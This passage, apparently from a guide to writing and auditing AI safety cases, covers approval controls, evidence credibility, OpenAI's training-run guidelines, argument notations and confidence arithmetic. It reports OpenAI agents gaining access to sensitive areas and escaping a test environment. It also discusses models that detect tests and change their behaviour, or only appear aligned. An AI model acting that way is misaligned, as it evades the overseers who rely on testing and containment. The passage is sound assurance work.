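To confirm that this control exists, the auditor checks the tool setting that requires an approval and the record of one real release. A policy document isn't enough, because it shows only what the company intended.

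The design takes longer to check. The auditor tries to deploy a change in a test environment, first without approval and then with approval from a developer's account. The tool should refuse both. Next, the auditor asks which changes never pass through the tool. If developers can edit the agent's instructions in a separate console, the design fails for instructions, however carefully the director reads everything else. The auditor also has to consider whether the director can understand the test results and has the authority to delay a release that the sales team has promised to a customer.

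To test whether the control operated over six months, the auditor looks for an approval for each change listed in the deployment tool. Starting from the folder of approvals would miss any change that nobody approved. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the same approach for computer access: the auditor samples the list of staff who have left and confirms from the tickets that the company revoked their access. A short script can compare the approval and deployment times for all 60 releases. The auditor then repeats the director's review for a few releases, reading the results and deciding whether they met the criteria. AS 2201 calls this re-performance and ranks it as the strongest type of test, above inspecting documents, watching people work and asking them questions, which is never enough by itself.

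The auditor might find that 57 of the 60 changes had approval in time and that an administrator pushed the other three through as urgent fixes. In a financial audit, a control can be effective despite occasional deviations, and the auditor has to judge how much they matter. For the email agent, three urgent fixes that the director reviewed the next morning are probably tolerable. For a developer whose unreleased model might help someone build a weapon, a single unapproved release could be the disaster the control was meant to prevent. The case should state in advance how many deviations are tolerable. If the number is zero, the design should make deviations physically difficult rather than depend on people remembering to get approval.

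An author can show that an approval process introduced last month exists and is well designed, but not yet that it works in practice, and should say when that evidence will be available. The companies that signed the White House accord may be in this position early in 2027, since any controls they introduce to meet its deadlines will be only weeks old. An emergency stop has a similar problem because it may go unused all year. Regular drills can supply the missing evidence, as long as the staff on duty don't know about them in advance.

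### What makes evidence credible

An approval that the deployment tool recorded at 14:05 on the day of the release is better evidence than minutes typed up the week before the audit. The minutes may be accurate, but whoever wrote them knew what the auditor would look for, and that may have influenced how they remembered the meeting. Records made at the time also preserve doubts that later proved unfounded, which help an auditor see how the decision was made.

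Nobody who benefits from a record should be able to change it. That includes the AI agent itself, which may have permission to write to the folder where its logs are stored. A company can send logs to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits, controlled by a team that neither builds the agent nor writes the case. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or to test the controls that keep it so. Even an unaltered log can be incomplete, for example if somebody switched logging off for a week.

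Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from within the company, and what the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than what arrives through someone else. The email company may hold a test report that its model supplier sent as a PDF. The report comes from outside, but the company could have edited it or left out pages. A recent addition to AS 1105 requires the auditor to find out how the company received and stored such information, and then to test either whether the company modified it or the controls over its handling. PCAOB (2025) applies the rule to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. The rule binds only financial auditors, but anyone auditing an AI system can do the same or ask the supplier for another copy. The supplier's report is independent of the email company but not of the model, because the supplier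 has an interest in a good result.

Another person should be able to repeat a test and get much the same result. Language models make this harder because the same prompt can produce different answers. Besides the score, the record should therefore include the exact prompts, the model version and settings, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. "The agent resisted 98 per cent of attacks" is hard to interpret if nobody knows whether the testers tried 50 attacks or 5,000, or who decided what counted as resisting.

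Evidence also has to match the version of the model now in use, since even an excellent test of an earlier version may be weak evidence about the current one. If the author marks each item in the index with the version it refers to, they can see at once which claims have lost their support after an update.

AS 1105 warns auditors that a large amount of evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. Twenty screenshots of successful tests, all chosen by the development team, are not much better than one. The standard also counts information that contradicts the company's claims as audit evidence, so an index that lists only favourable results is incomplete. When two sources disagree, the auditor has to investigate until the conflict is resolved.

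### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that apply several of these ideas to the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The guidelines came shortly after OpenAI paused the training of its latest model following reports of agents behaving unexpectedly and gaining access to sensitive areas, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

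OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" but doesn't promise them. It points out that each new level of AI capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into established practice.

The procedure for reviewing a training run is the part most useful to authors elsewhere. The Chinese financial journalist 卜 describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Once the documentation is complete, another team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of the reviewers can veto the run.

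When each reviewer has a veto, the others can't outvote the head of safety. But a veto is a weaker safeguard if the person holding it wants the run to go ahead. 凤凰网 lists heads of research and research vice presidents among the leaders responsible for training runs, so a reviewer may be judging their own project. An auditor should find out how often that happens and give more weight to vetoes held by people who aren't responsible for the run's progress.

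Leaders of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. They will look for flaws if the company gives them credit for finding one and pausing the run, but if they lose a bonus over every incident, they have a reason to describe incidents as something else. An auditor could look for this by comparing the raw alerts with the official incident list.

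The guidelines also give internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, access to the safety case, and give auditors enough access to check that it is valid. If a newly found problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, the company is to start a plan for pausing every affected run. A high-priority safety alert that nobody acknowledges within a set time should pause the run automatically. This last control is unusually easy to audit, because staff can raise a test alert and leave it unacknowledged while the auditor checks whether training stops.

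Some of the guidelines concern the evidence itself. 卜 reports that OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of agents' activity in reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Auditors have long had the same difficulty with people, since staff may perform a task differently while someone is watching, according to AS 1105. Developers should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model has contributed to, because it may have written training data for other models or graded their work.

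OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it published them and expected revisions, so the published text is evidence only of their design. To show that the review procedure exists and works, OpenAI would need to produce the dissent reports, the training teams' replies, and records of which runs the reviewers delayed or stopped.

The dissent reports also depend on people feeling free to disagree. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals and the way the company communicated them had left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers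 in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Whichever account is right, a mild dissent report could come from a safe run or from a nervous employee. It would help the auditor to interview the reports' writers privately, and to find out who chose them and whether any report has ever changed a decision.

A small company can copy much of this cheaply. At the email company, someone from the complaints department could spend half a day trying to prove the case wrong. The developers would answer the objections in writing before the operations director or the data protection officer signed, and either of those two could veto a release.

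## How to write the argument from claim to evidence

Authors usually write an assurance argument from the top claim down to the evidence. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association, gives a six-step method for doing so. With hazards and confidence added, the work goes like this:

1. State a main claim that could turn out to be false.
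2. List the hazards that could make it false.
3. Divide the claim into smaller ones.
4. Explain why the smaller claims are enough when taken together.
5. Attach evidence to each claim at the bottom.
6. Record the assumptions.
7. State how confident the author is, and why.

An author who already has test reports can also start at the bottom, by writing down what each report shows and building upward. The author may then stop at whatever claim the reports happen to support, so it is safer to write the top claim before reading them.

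### The claim and its hazards

The claim "the email agent is safe" is too vague to disprove. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a top-level claim should identify the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system and how much risk is acceptable. The email company might therefore claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 emails its complaints team sends using version 4.2 of the agent contain another customer's personal data. Counting those emails could show that the claim is false. A full safety case would need similar claims for other harms, such as bad advice.

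Feakins and colleagues take their definitions from the international ISO/IEC Guide 51. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. At the email company, the agent's access to every customer's records is a hazard, and a reply that gives one customer's address to another is a hazardous event.

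Safety engineers try to remove a hazard before they try to manage it. The company could do this by letting the agent open only the records of the customer it is answering. If that isn't practical, the company can make the event less likely by having staff check each draft, or less severe by keeping bank details out of the records the agent sees.

### How far to reduce a risk

Some risk will remain, and the author has to explain why the company did not reduce it further. To argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the author lists the precautions the company rejected, with figures showing that the cost of each is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

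Suppose that having a second person check every draft would cost £60,000 a year and prevent about two disclosures, each doing roughly £1,000 of harm. The cost is 30 times the benefit, so the company could reasonably refuse. An automatic check for addresses that don't match the recipient might cost £2,000 a year and prevent one disclosure. That cost is only twice the benefit, which is not grossly disproportionate, so the company should install the check. The law sets no fixed ratio, and the author has to defend the one the company used.

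The principle is harder to apply to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. They suggest the principle eases this problem by letting a risk owner go ahead once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm really is infinite, no precaution is disproportionate, including never releasing the model. A developer therefore also needs an upper limit on the risk it will accept, however large the benefit, and should apply the principle only below that limit. British regulators do roughly this. The principle is still useful to a reviewer, who can ask why the developer didn't adopt a safeguard that a competitor already uses.

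### Dividing the claim and supporting the parts

The author can divide a claim by hazard, by stage of the system's life, by component or by control. Dividing by hazard lets a reviewer check the argument against the hazard log. Dividing by life stage brings in decisions the developer made before release. Dividing by component suits a product with parts from several suppliers, but the author has to add a claim about how the parts interact, because two parts that each work can still fail in combination. Dividing by control shows which safeguards matter most.

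Many arguments divide claims in more than one way. Feakins and colleagues give an example whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They first divide this claim by hazardous event. One event is that the model has abilities that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and the other is that it only appears to share its developers' aims. Under each event, they group the controls by whether they apply during development, during deployment or after deployment.

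However an author divides a claim into smaller ones, they must explain why the smaller claims are enough to support it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer claims that it would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and engineers take the model offline within one more. These add up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. The paper adds that condition to the argument as a separate claim, so a reviewer can ask what happens if the alert arrives on a Friday night.

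An argument divided by hazard requires the hazard log to contain every important hazard. Nobody can prove that for an AI system, but the author can describe who searched for hazards, how they searched and when they stopped finding new ones.

Evidence is useful if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. Barrett and colleagues follow the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in measuring evidence by how much it changes the probability of the claim. Suppose an author gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, and expects the agent to pass a test 95 per cent of the time if the claim is true. A pass raises the probability of the claim to only 51 per cent if the agent would also pass 90 per cent of the time when the claim was false, but to 95 per cent if it would pass just 5 per cent of the time when the claim was false.

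A second test adds the most evidence when it works differently from the first. After 300 simulated attacks on the agent, the company would probably learn more from searching last month's sent mail than from running 300 more attacks of the same kind.

Assumptions also affect the claims above them. One way to handle an assumption is to carry it upward as a condition on every higher claim, as *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes. If the accuracy of the agent's replies depends on the supplier not having changed the model, the top claim depends on that too. The author should state the condition in the top claim, where the director who signs the case will see it.

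### Two notations, and when prose is enough

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s to draw arguments as boxes joined by arrows. The main alternative is the claims-arguments-evidence notation (CAE) of the British safety firm Adelard, which the company explains in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. The two have much the same elements:

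| GSN element | What it contains | Nearest CAE element | Example from the email company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (rectangle) | A claim | Claim | No draft leaves the company without approval |
| Strategy (parallelogram) | How the author divides the goal | Argument | Take each route out of the company in turn |
| Solution (circle) | A reference to evidence | Evidence | Results of attempts to bypass the queue |
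| Context (rounded box) | Scope and definitions | Text within the claim | "Draft" includes calendar invitations |
| Assumption (oval marked A) | Something the argument relies on but doesn't support | A separate claim, or text within one | Staff don't share passwords |
| Justification (oval marked J) | Why a goal or strategy is reasonable | A separate claim, or text within one | The list of routes comes from the network team's inventory |

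In GSN, an arrow with a solid head means "supported by" and one with a hollow head means "in the context of".

In CAE, the argument element is optional. Adelard lets an author link a claim directly to its support if the reasoning is straightforward or the audience already understands it. Barrett and colleagues use a stricter version, in which every link must be one of a few standard types. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to check, and evidence incorporation connects a claim to a result. Each link has a side-claim that explains why it holds. For example, an author might replace "customers understand the replies" with "customers rarely write back to ask what a reply meant". The side-claim would have to account for customers who are confused but don't write back.

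Neither notation makes an argument valid. Herd and colleagues observe that GSN leaves experts to judge whether a goal needs all the boxes beneath it or only one. A reader who sees a filter and a human reviewer below the same goal can't tell whether both have to work or one is a backup for the other. The author should write "all of" or "any of" in the strategy.

Large diagrams can also become a distraction. In his Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave criticised consultants for GSN charts that could be yards long and became an end in themselves. He also warned that a top goal declaring an aircraft acceptably safe can lead people to assume the conclusion. SCSC's list of common errors includes the "essay in the box", jumping ahead and "leaps of faith".

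Prose is enough when a reader can hold the whole argument in mind, as with the approval queue for the agent's emails. A diagram is worth the effort when the case has dozens of claims, one test supports several claims, or different teams maintain different branches. Either way, the author should number the claims so that the hazard log and the index of evidence can refer to them.

### A vocabulary for AI cases

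Lee and colleagues sort the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases into types. The types can overlap, and they mainly help an author notice what sort of support a claim needs.

| Part | Type | Meaning | Example from the email company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Absolute | Acceptably safe for a stated purpose | The agent is acceptably safe for answering complaints |
| Claim | Marginal | At least as safe as something else | Replies contain no more errors than staff made unaided |
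| Claim | Constrained | Safe within stated limits | The agent is safe for written messages in English |
| Claim | Capability-limited | Safe because the system can't do something | The agent can't send email |
| Argument | Demonstrative | The controls together meet the criteria | If the filter misses personal data, a reviewer will catch it |
| Argument | Comparative | Results are no worse than a baseline | Staff and agent answered the same 500 messages |
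| Argument | Risk-based | Estimated risk is below a limit, or the system follows a risk framework | Expected disclosures are below the limit |
| Argument | Causal | The team found the cause of a failure and removed it | Wrong addresses came from a database fault, now fixed |
| Argument | Capability-oriented | A barrier or trained refusal prevents the harm | The agent has no mail account |
| Argument | Normative | The system meets accepted standards | The company follows ISO/IEC 42001 |
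| Evidence | Empirical | Tests and user studies | Simulated attacks |
| Evidence | Comparative | Benchmarks against people or other systems | Error rates for staff and agent |
| Evidence | Model-based | Calculations or simulations of risk | Estimated disclosures per year |
| Evidence | Expert-derived | Structured judgement | A privacy lawyer's review |
| Evidence | Formal | Mathematical proof of a property | Proof that the permissions allow no other route |
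| Evidence | Operational | Records from real use | Logs of sent mail |
| Evidence | Mechanistic | Study of the model's internal workings | Analysis of what triggers a refusal |

The evidence available for a capability-limited claim depends on where the limit comes from. If a separate filter stops the agent from promising refunds, an engineer can inspect it. But if the model refuses because of its training, the company mostly has to rely on tests, and a new way of asking may get round the refusal. Lee and colleagues class arguments from trained refusal as mainly deductive, like arguments from access controls. That seems generous, since refusals in every tested scenario don't logically guarantee a refusal in the next one.

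One of Lee and colleagues' examples is an argument from compliance: the system follows the developer's safety framework, no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks, and so the system is safe. The logic is valid, but the second premise needs its own supporting argument.

Lee and colleagues combine the types into four templates for common situations:

- **Discovery during testing.** The system is safe for certain tasks under certain controls. Testers look for unexpected behaviour, explain and fix what they find, and measure the risk that remains.
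- **No agreed right answer.** The system is at least as safe as a named comparator on stated measures.
- **Frequent updates.** The system remains acceptably safe after an update, because the change went through approval, the new version does no worse than the old one in tests, and live indicators stay within set limits.
- **Several numerical limits.** The system meets every limit, and the author explains which one takes priority if they conflict.

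### A worked example: scoring government tenders

Lee and colleagues try out the second template on a government pilot. Two officials used to score each tender independently and settle differences by discussion or through a third person. The pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which received the tender and the scoring criteria in its instructions. The team avoided training it on past decisions because a model that had learned to copy officials would agree with them for the wrong reason.

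In GSN terms, the argument looks roughly like this:

- **Goal:** Evaluation by one AI reviewer and one official is at least as safe, fair and reliable as evaluation by two officials.
- **Context:** No tender has a definitive correct score. The comparator is the existing process with two officials.
- **Justification:** Procurement policy already accepts that process.
- **First strategy:** Compare how inconsistent the two pairs are. **Solution:** On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency was 2.8 per cent with the AI and 3.0 per cent without it, a difference of −0.2 percentage points.
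- **Second strategy:** Show that inconsistency is below a limit fixed in advance. **Solution:** The AI pair's 2.8 per cent is below the 5 per cent limit, with 95 per cent confidence.

The comparator is clear, both pairs scored the same tenders under the same protocol, and the evidence includes the dataset and scripts, so another team could check the analysis. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system, but their argument has several weak points.

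The goal is much broader than the evidence. It includes safety and fairness. The team measured inconsistency, fairness and the quality of the justifications, but gave figures only for inconsistency. High consistency also doesn't show that the judgements are right, because the model and the official could both favour well-written bids over good ones.

The second strategy tests the wrong number. The template requires the difference between the two processes to stay within a margin, but the case study compares the AI pair's own inconsistency rate with 5 per cent. Applying the margin to the difference wouldn't help much, because a five-point margin would let inconsistency rise from 3 to 8 per cent.

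The sample is also small for such a fine comparison. If the percentages are shares of the 200 tenders, each pair disagreed on about six. If the two sets of results are independent, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −3.5 to +3.1 points, so the data are compatible with the AI having doubled the rate of disagreement. To estimate the difference to within one point, the team would need more than 2,000 tenders.

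Finally, the reviewers in the trial worked independently, but the system is also meant to give the remaining official scores and written reasons. An official who reads those first may defer to them. Inconsistency would then fall while the decisions got worse.

A more defensible top claim would be that, on tenders like those in the trial, the named version of the model increases disagreement by less than four points. That supports a longer pilot in which two officials still score every tender. Before the AI replaces anyone, the author would need further claims: that the result holds for real tenders, that small suppliers don't lose out, that text hidden in a bid can't influence the model, and that officials record their own scores before seeing the AI's.

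### The arithmetic of confidence

When a conclusion needs every one of its supporting claims, small doubts add up quickly. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims and the case's author is 95 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, the author would need about 99.5 per cent confidence in each claim.

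If the claims aren't independent, the author can instead add up their chances of being false. With ten claims that each have a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 50 per cent. This guarantees only 50 per cent confidence in the conclusion, though the true figure could be as high as 95 per cent if the claims are either all true or all false. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of this second method too, but the guarantee holds without it.

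The seven-day example has seven components, counting the side-claims. With made-up probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent for the three main pieces of evidence, multiplying gave a probability of about 20 per cent for the conclusion. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100 per cent gave a negative number, which was rounded up to zero. To reach 95 per cent under either method, every component would need about 99.3 per cent, and the example is only a fragment of a full case.

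Test results need a different calculation. An agent that handles 300 representative trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate above zero. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without failing (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times), so 1 per cent is the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The email company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support its claim of fewer than 1 disclosure in 10,000 emails. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent.

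Multiplying or adding doubts works only when the conclusion needs every claim. If either of two safeguards would be enough, and each works 95 per cent of the time independently of the other, at least one works 99.75 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't hold if one fault can disable both, which is why *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering common causes of failure.

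The bound from 300 trials assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the testers would notice a failure, and that the system hasn't changed since. It doesn't apply to 300 rewordings of one question, or to attackers who keep trying until something works. It also fails if the model detects a test and behaves differently. Neither calculation covers a hazard that nobody listed.

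Authors should also keep a probability stated in a claim separate from their confidence in the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous assurance cases, gives an example of a claim that contains a probability: "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines" (99.9 per cent). An author who makes this claim may still doubt that the tests behind the figure resembled real use, and has to deal with such doubts separately.

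Other methods try to avoid a single probability. One counts how many specific doubts about a case the author has resolved, such as seven out of nine. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that the result is not a probability, and the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. An author could also raise the score by listing and resolving trivial doubts.

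Herd and colleagues use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With their usual settings, belief is the number of favourable results divided by the total number of results plus two. Eight passes and no failures give 80 per cent belief, no disbelief and 20 per cent uncertainty. Eighty passes and 20 failures give about 78 per cent belief, 20 per cent disbelief and 2 per cent uncertainty. Reporting belief alone, at about 80 per cent in both cases, would hide that the first system needs more tests and the second needs repair.

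Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but thought that trying improved the case. The multiplication method perversely gives a lower score to an author who spells out more steps than to one who leaves them out. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method Barrett and colleagues tested, think the absolute figures mean little and recommend using them only to compare arguments or to decide where more work would help. Of 19 practitioners whose interviews Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

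It is therefore best to give numbers for individual claims where trials support them, and to explain the other doubts in words. The risk owner would learn less from a headline such as "94 per cent confident that the system is safe" than from knowing which two or three claims are most likely to be wrong.

### The dispute over method

Safety engineers and frontier AI researchers disagree about how much of this method AI developers have adopted. Feakins and colleagues, writing from the engineering side, argue that frontier AI safety cases focus on the decision to deploy, neglect development and sometimes omit the reasoning that connects claims to evidence. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries, which makes little sense if the researchers leave out the methods those industries used.

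The papers they criticise mostly justify their focus on deployment as a choice of scope. Clymer and colleagues (2024), whose framework much of the later work uses, wrote about deployment because developers have to decide whether to deploy a model, and noted that others could adapt the framework to decisions about continuing to train one. Buhl and colleagues based their definition on the Ministry of Defence's and briefly discussed the rest of a system's life. Hilton and colleagues (2025), at the UK's AI Security Institute, included steps during development and suggested separate cases for stages such as pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of data. They also listed open problems, including which top-level claim to use.

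Researchers also focus on the finished model because its abilities often become clear only in testing. Lee and colleagues see assurance cases for AI moving from justifying a system's design to justifying its behaviour.

The OpenAI models that escaped a test environment did their harm before release, so a case about deployment would have come too late. This supports the engineers' point about timing. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs resemble the separate cases that Hilton and colleagues suggested. Feakins and colleagues dislike separate cases because decisions at one stage affect the others. A developer could meet both concerns by writing a case for each stage and listing in it the assumptions taken from the previous one.

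The engineers' main example of missing reasoning is a published template for arguing that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks. The template links one of its claims, that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, directly to evidence. Adelard's rules allow such a link when the reasoning is obvious, which it isn't here.

Barrett and colleagues used the same template and filled in some of the missing steps. In their version, no new type of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, so an AI-enabled one won't either, and the developer can take the model offline within that week. They don't present this as a strong argument. But writing out the steps lets a reader see that past attackers didn't have the model, and that the claim has changed from "no risk" to "less than $1 billion of damage".

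The engineers' alternative is also unfinished. Feakins and colleagues take the evidence in their example from published research on frontier AI and don't apply it to a particular model. Their approach would be more convincing with a development branch for a real system. The branch could record, for instance, whether the developer removed material about dangerous pathogens from the training data, how it checked that the removal worked and why it didn't remove more. The email company can't write such a branch for its supplier's model, but it can write one for its own product, starting with the decision not to give the agent a mail account.

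## How to find the gaps in a case

A reviewer can look for gaps in four ways: tracing the links between hazards, controls, tests and documents, raising specific objections to the argument, comparing the case with the running system, and having a language model read the case. Tracing takes the least effort and should usually come first, because there is little point in debating what a test shows if nobody has run it on the current version of the system.

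### Tracing in both directions

The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, as Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, note. Someone who reads such a case from start to finish is unlikely to notice that one hazard on page 212 has no test. Tracing replaces the reading with a series of small checks:

1. Take a hazard from the hazard log and find the control that the case relies on.
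2. Find the test of that control, and open the report to make sure it describes the right one.
3. Compare the version in the report with the version now running.
4. Write down the first link that is missing, and go on to the next hazard.

Suppose the email company's log lists 40 hazards, and the reviewer gets these results:

| Link | Hazards that have it | Hazards that stop here | Usual remedy for those that stop |
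|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the log | 40 | – | – |
| A control | 34 | 6 | Build a control, restrict what the agent does, or ask the risk owner to accept the risk |
| A test of the control | 29 | 5 | Run the test |
| A test on the current version | 22 | 7 | Repeat the test, or show that the update couldn't have changed the result |

Only 22 of the 40 hazards, or 55 per cent, are fully traced to a control with a current test. The company could truthfully report higher figures, since 85 per cent of hazards have a control, 85 per cent of those controls have a test, and 76 per cent of those tests are current. But a hazard needs all three, and multiplying the three figures gives 55 per cent.

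The other 18 hazards need different amounts of work. The six without a control could take months of engineering, or an hour of writing if somebody built a control and forgot to log it. (The next section explains how to tell these apart.) The five with untested controls need tests, and some controls may fail, so the company doesn't yet know how much work these hazards will take. Of the seven with outdated tests, some may need nothing new, such as those that rely on the mail server's permissions when only the model has changed.

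A company that wants a better score will start with the outdated tests. Updating all seven might take an afternoon and would raise the score to 72.5 per cent, but the most dangerous hazard might be among the six that still have no control. The reviewer should therefore report the three groups separately and list the most severe hazards by name.

To trace backward, the reviewer opens each document in the evidence folder and looks for the claim it supports. A document that supports no claim may be left over from an old version of the case, but it may also record a bad result. For example, if a report shows that the agent gave order histories to callers who got their own names wrong, and no claim mentions it, the author may have deleted the claim when the test failed. Backward tracing also shows how many claims depend on each document. If one test report supports 11 claims, a mistake in it affects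 all 11.

Tracing catches missing and outdated links. It can't catch a hazard that nobody logged, since that hazard isn't among the 40, and it doesn't show whether a document supports the claim it is linked to. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) gives an example of this second problem. A European plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically claimed that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Four statements were given as support, and a trace would have found all four links in place. But three of the statements said only that someone had specified various parts of the training, which doesn't show that the training is any good.

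### Challenging the argument with defeaters

To find faults in the reasoning, a reviewer has to argue against it. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute gave this a theoretical basis, which is that people should become more confident in a claim as they eliminate reasons to doubt it. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

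The specific doubts are defeaters, and engineers sort them by what they attack. Take the claim that the agent's replies never reveal another customer's data:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim itself is false. For example, a customer received somebody else's address last Tuesday.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The testers may have used invented customers who all had different surnames, so the agent had no chance to confuse two people called Patel.
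- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence and attacks the step from it to the claim. The tests may have been sound but covered only English, while a fifth of the customers write in Polish.

In eliminative argumentation, the author builds the whole case by listing every reason why the top claim could be false and then showing why each one doesn't apply. This makes it harder for the author to look only for favourable evidence. The method's weakness is that the list may be incomplete, even if the author has ruled out everything on it.

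Assurance 2.0, the method of Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, keeps the ordinary argument from evidence up to the claim and uses defeaters to test it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe the steps:

1. The reviewer attaches a doubt to any part of the argument. It can be as vague as a feeling that something is missing.
2. The team either dismisses the doubt as unwarranted or sharpens it into a specific counter-claim.
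3. The team investigates the counter-claim with an argument and evidence of its own, which other people can challenge in turn.
4. If the counter-claim is true, the author changes the case, and perhaps the system too. If the flaw is small enough, the author can instead record it as a residual risk.
5. If the counter-claim is false, it stays in the file as a comment, so that the next reviewer with the same worry can read the answer.

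While a defeater is open, the method's software marks that part of the argument and every claim above it as unsupported, including the top claim. A single open defeater can therefore hold up a large case for a long time, so Barrett and colleagues recommend investigating the most significant defeaters first.

The goal is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, or certainty that no overlooked or unresolved doubt would change the conclusion. Nobody can be fully sure of this, because a team can't know which doubts it has overlooked. In practice, confidence depends on how hard people have looked for doubts, which the software doesn't record. It treats each step of reasoning as sound until someone attaches a defeater, and its logic check covers only whether evidence is present, so people must judge the quality of that evidence. A case with no open defeaters may have been reviewed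 thoroughly or not at all. Reviewers should therefore list the steps they have examined, including those in which they found no problems.

### A catalogue of bad arguments

Bloomfield and colleagues leave the search for defeaters to a separate document. One place to start is the catalogue that Greenwell and colleagues drew up after reading three real safety cases and five general lists of fallacies. It has 33 fallacies in eight groups. The examples here are from the email company:

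| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The claim is used to support itself | The filter is reliable because it stops every leak it detects |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material hides a weak point | Forty pages on data centre security under a claim about wrong refunds |
| Fallacious appeals | The support is an authority or custom that has no bearing on the claim | Our competitors use the same model |
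| Mathematical fallacies | The statistics don't support the conclusion | Twenty test messages show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 |
| Unsupported assertions | There is no evidence | No other hazards are credible |
| Anecdotal arguments | A few instances stand for all of them | A supervisor caught a leak in May, so supervisors catch leaks |
| Omission of key evidence | Something essential is missing | Engineers tested the filter and the reviewers separately, but never together |
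| Linguistic fallacies | A word is vague or changes its meaning | "Approved" means "read" in one claim and "clicked" in another |

"No other hazards are credible" is an example of arguing from ignorance, which is common in AI assurance cases because so many of their claims are about what a model can't do. Greenwell and colleagues don't count such an argument as a fallacy if the author describes a thorough enough search that found nothing.

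The catalogue leaves out deliberate deception and wishful thinking, on the assumption that safety arguments rarely contain them openly. A reviewer shouldn't assume this of a case written to meet a launch date.

The two reviewers eventually settled on 45 fallacies in the three cases (29, 2 and 14), but only eight had been spotted by both. This was partly because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring error. They also marked entirely different passages as ambiguous in one of the cases.

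A company can use such disagreement to estimate how many flaws both reviewers missed. In the case with 14 fallacies, one reviewer found ten, the other found eight, and four were on both lists. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two overlapping samples by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 fallacies, so both reviewers missed about six. The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Reviewers tend to miss the same subtle flaws, so the true number is probably higher. Even a rough estimate is a good reason to have two people review a case separately before they compare notes.

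### An outside review of a Google DeepMind case

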